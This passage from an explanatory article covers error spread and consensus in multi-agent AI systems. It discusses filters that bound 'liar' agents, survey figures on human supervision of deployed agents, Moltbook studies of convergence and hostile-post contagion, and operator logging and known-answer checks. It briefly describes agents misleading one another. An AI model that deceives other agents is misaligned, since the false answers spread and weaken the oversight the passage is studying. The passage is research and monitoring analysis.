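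Designers can also enforce some assumptions in software. For example, a program could trim the list of numbers an agent reads, then replace any proposal outside the remaining range with the nearest value inside it. As long as there are no more liars than the filter allows for, honest agents would then stay within the range of their starting values, whatever the model writes. If the program also computed the average itself, the convergence proof would apply, but the agents would contribute no judgement after their first answer.

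### Evidence from deployed systems

No published study appears to report slip, contagion and recovery rates for a multi-agent system in commercial use. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the broadest survey of such systems, describes how teams build and evaluate agents, and covers 86 deployed systems and 20 detailed case studies from 2025. Of the systems, 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, and in 68% an agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Such frequent supervision would limit how far errors can spread, so experiments without it may overstate the risk in these systems, although agents may now run unattended for longer.

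The nearest thing to public data on convergence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with more than two million registered accounts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) converted posts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The daily average of these lists soon became almost constant, while individual posts remained as varied as before. After an agent commented on a post, its later posts moved no closer to that post than to a random one from the same day. The average of tens of thousands of posts can be stable even if no agent influences another, so a constant average is not evidence of consensus.

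*MoltNet* (2026) found more influence among 148,000 Moltbook agents. They converged on the norms of their communities, and early hostile posts led to more conflict in later replies. The studies' results may differ partly because agents can adapt to a thread without changing what they post elsewhere.

Neither study can fully separate the agents' behaviour from that of their owners. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses irregular posting times as a sign that a person is intervening. If many agents suddenly adopt the same opinion, the cause could be contagion or one person controlling them all.

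Operators of commercial systems could collect better data. Their software passes the messages between agents, so it can record what each agent had read before it changed its answer. Where people already check the results, their corrections could show which answers were false. Operators could also occasionally insert questions with known answers and count how often agents make mistakes, mislead one another and recover.
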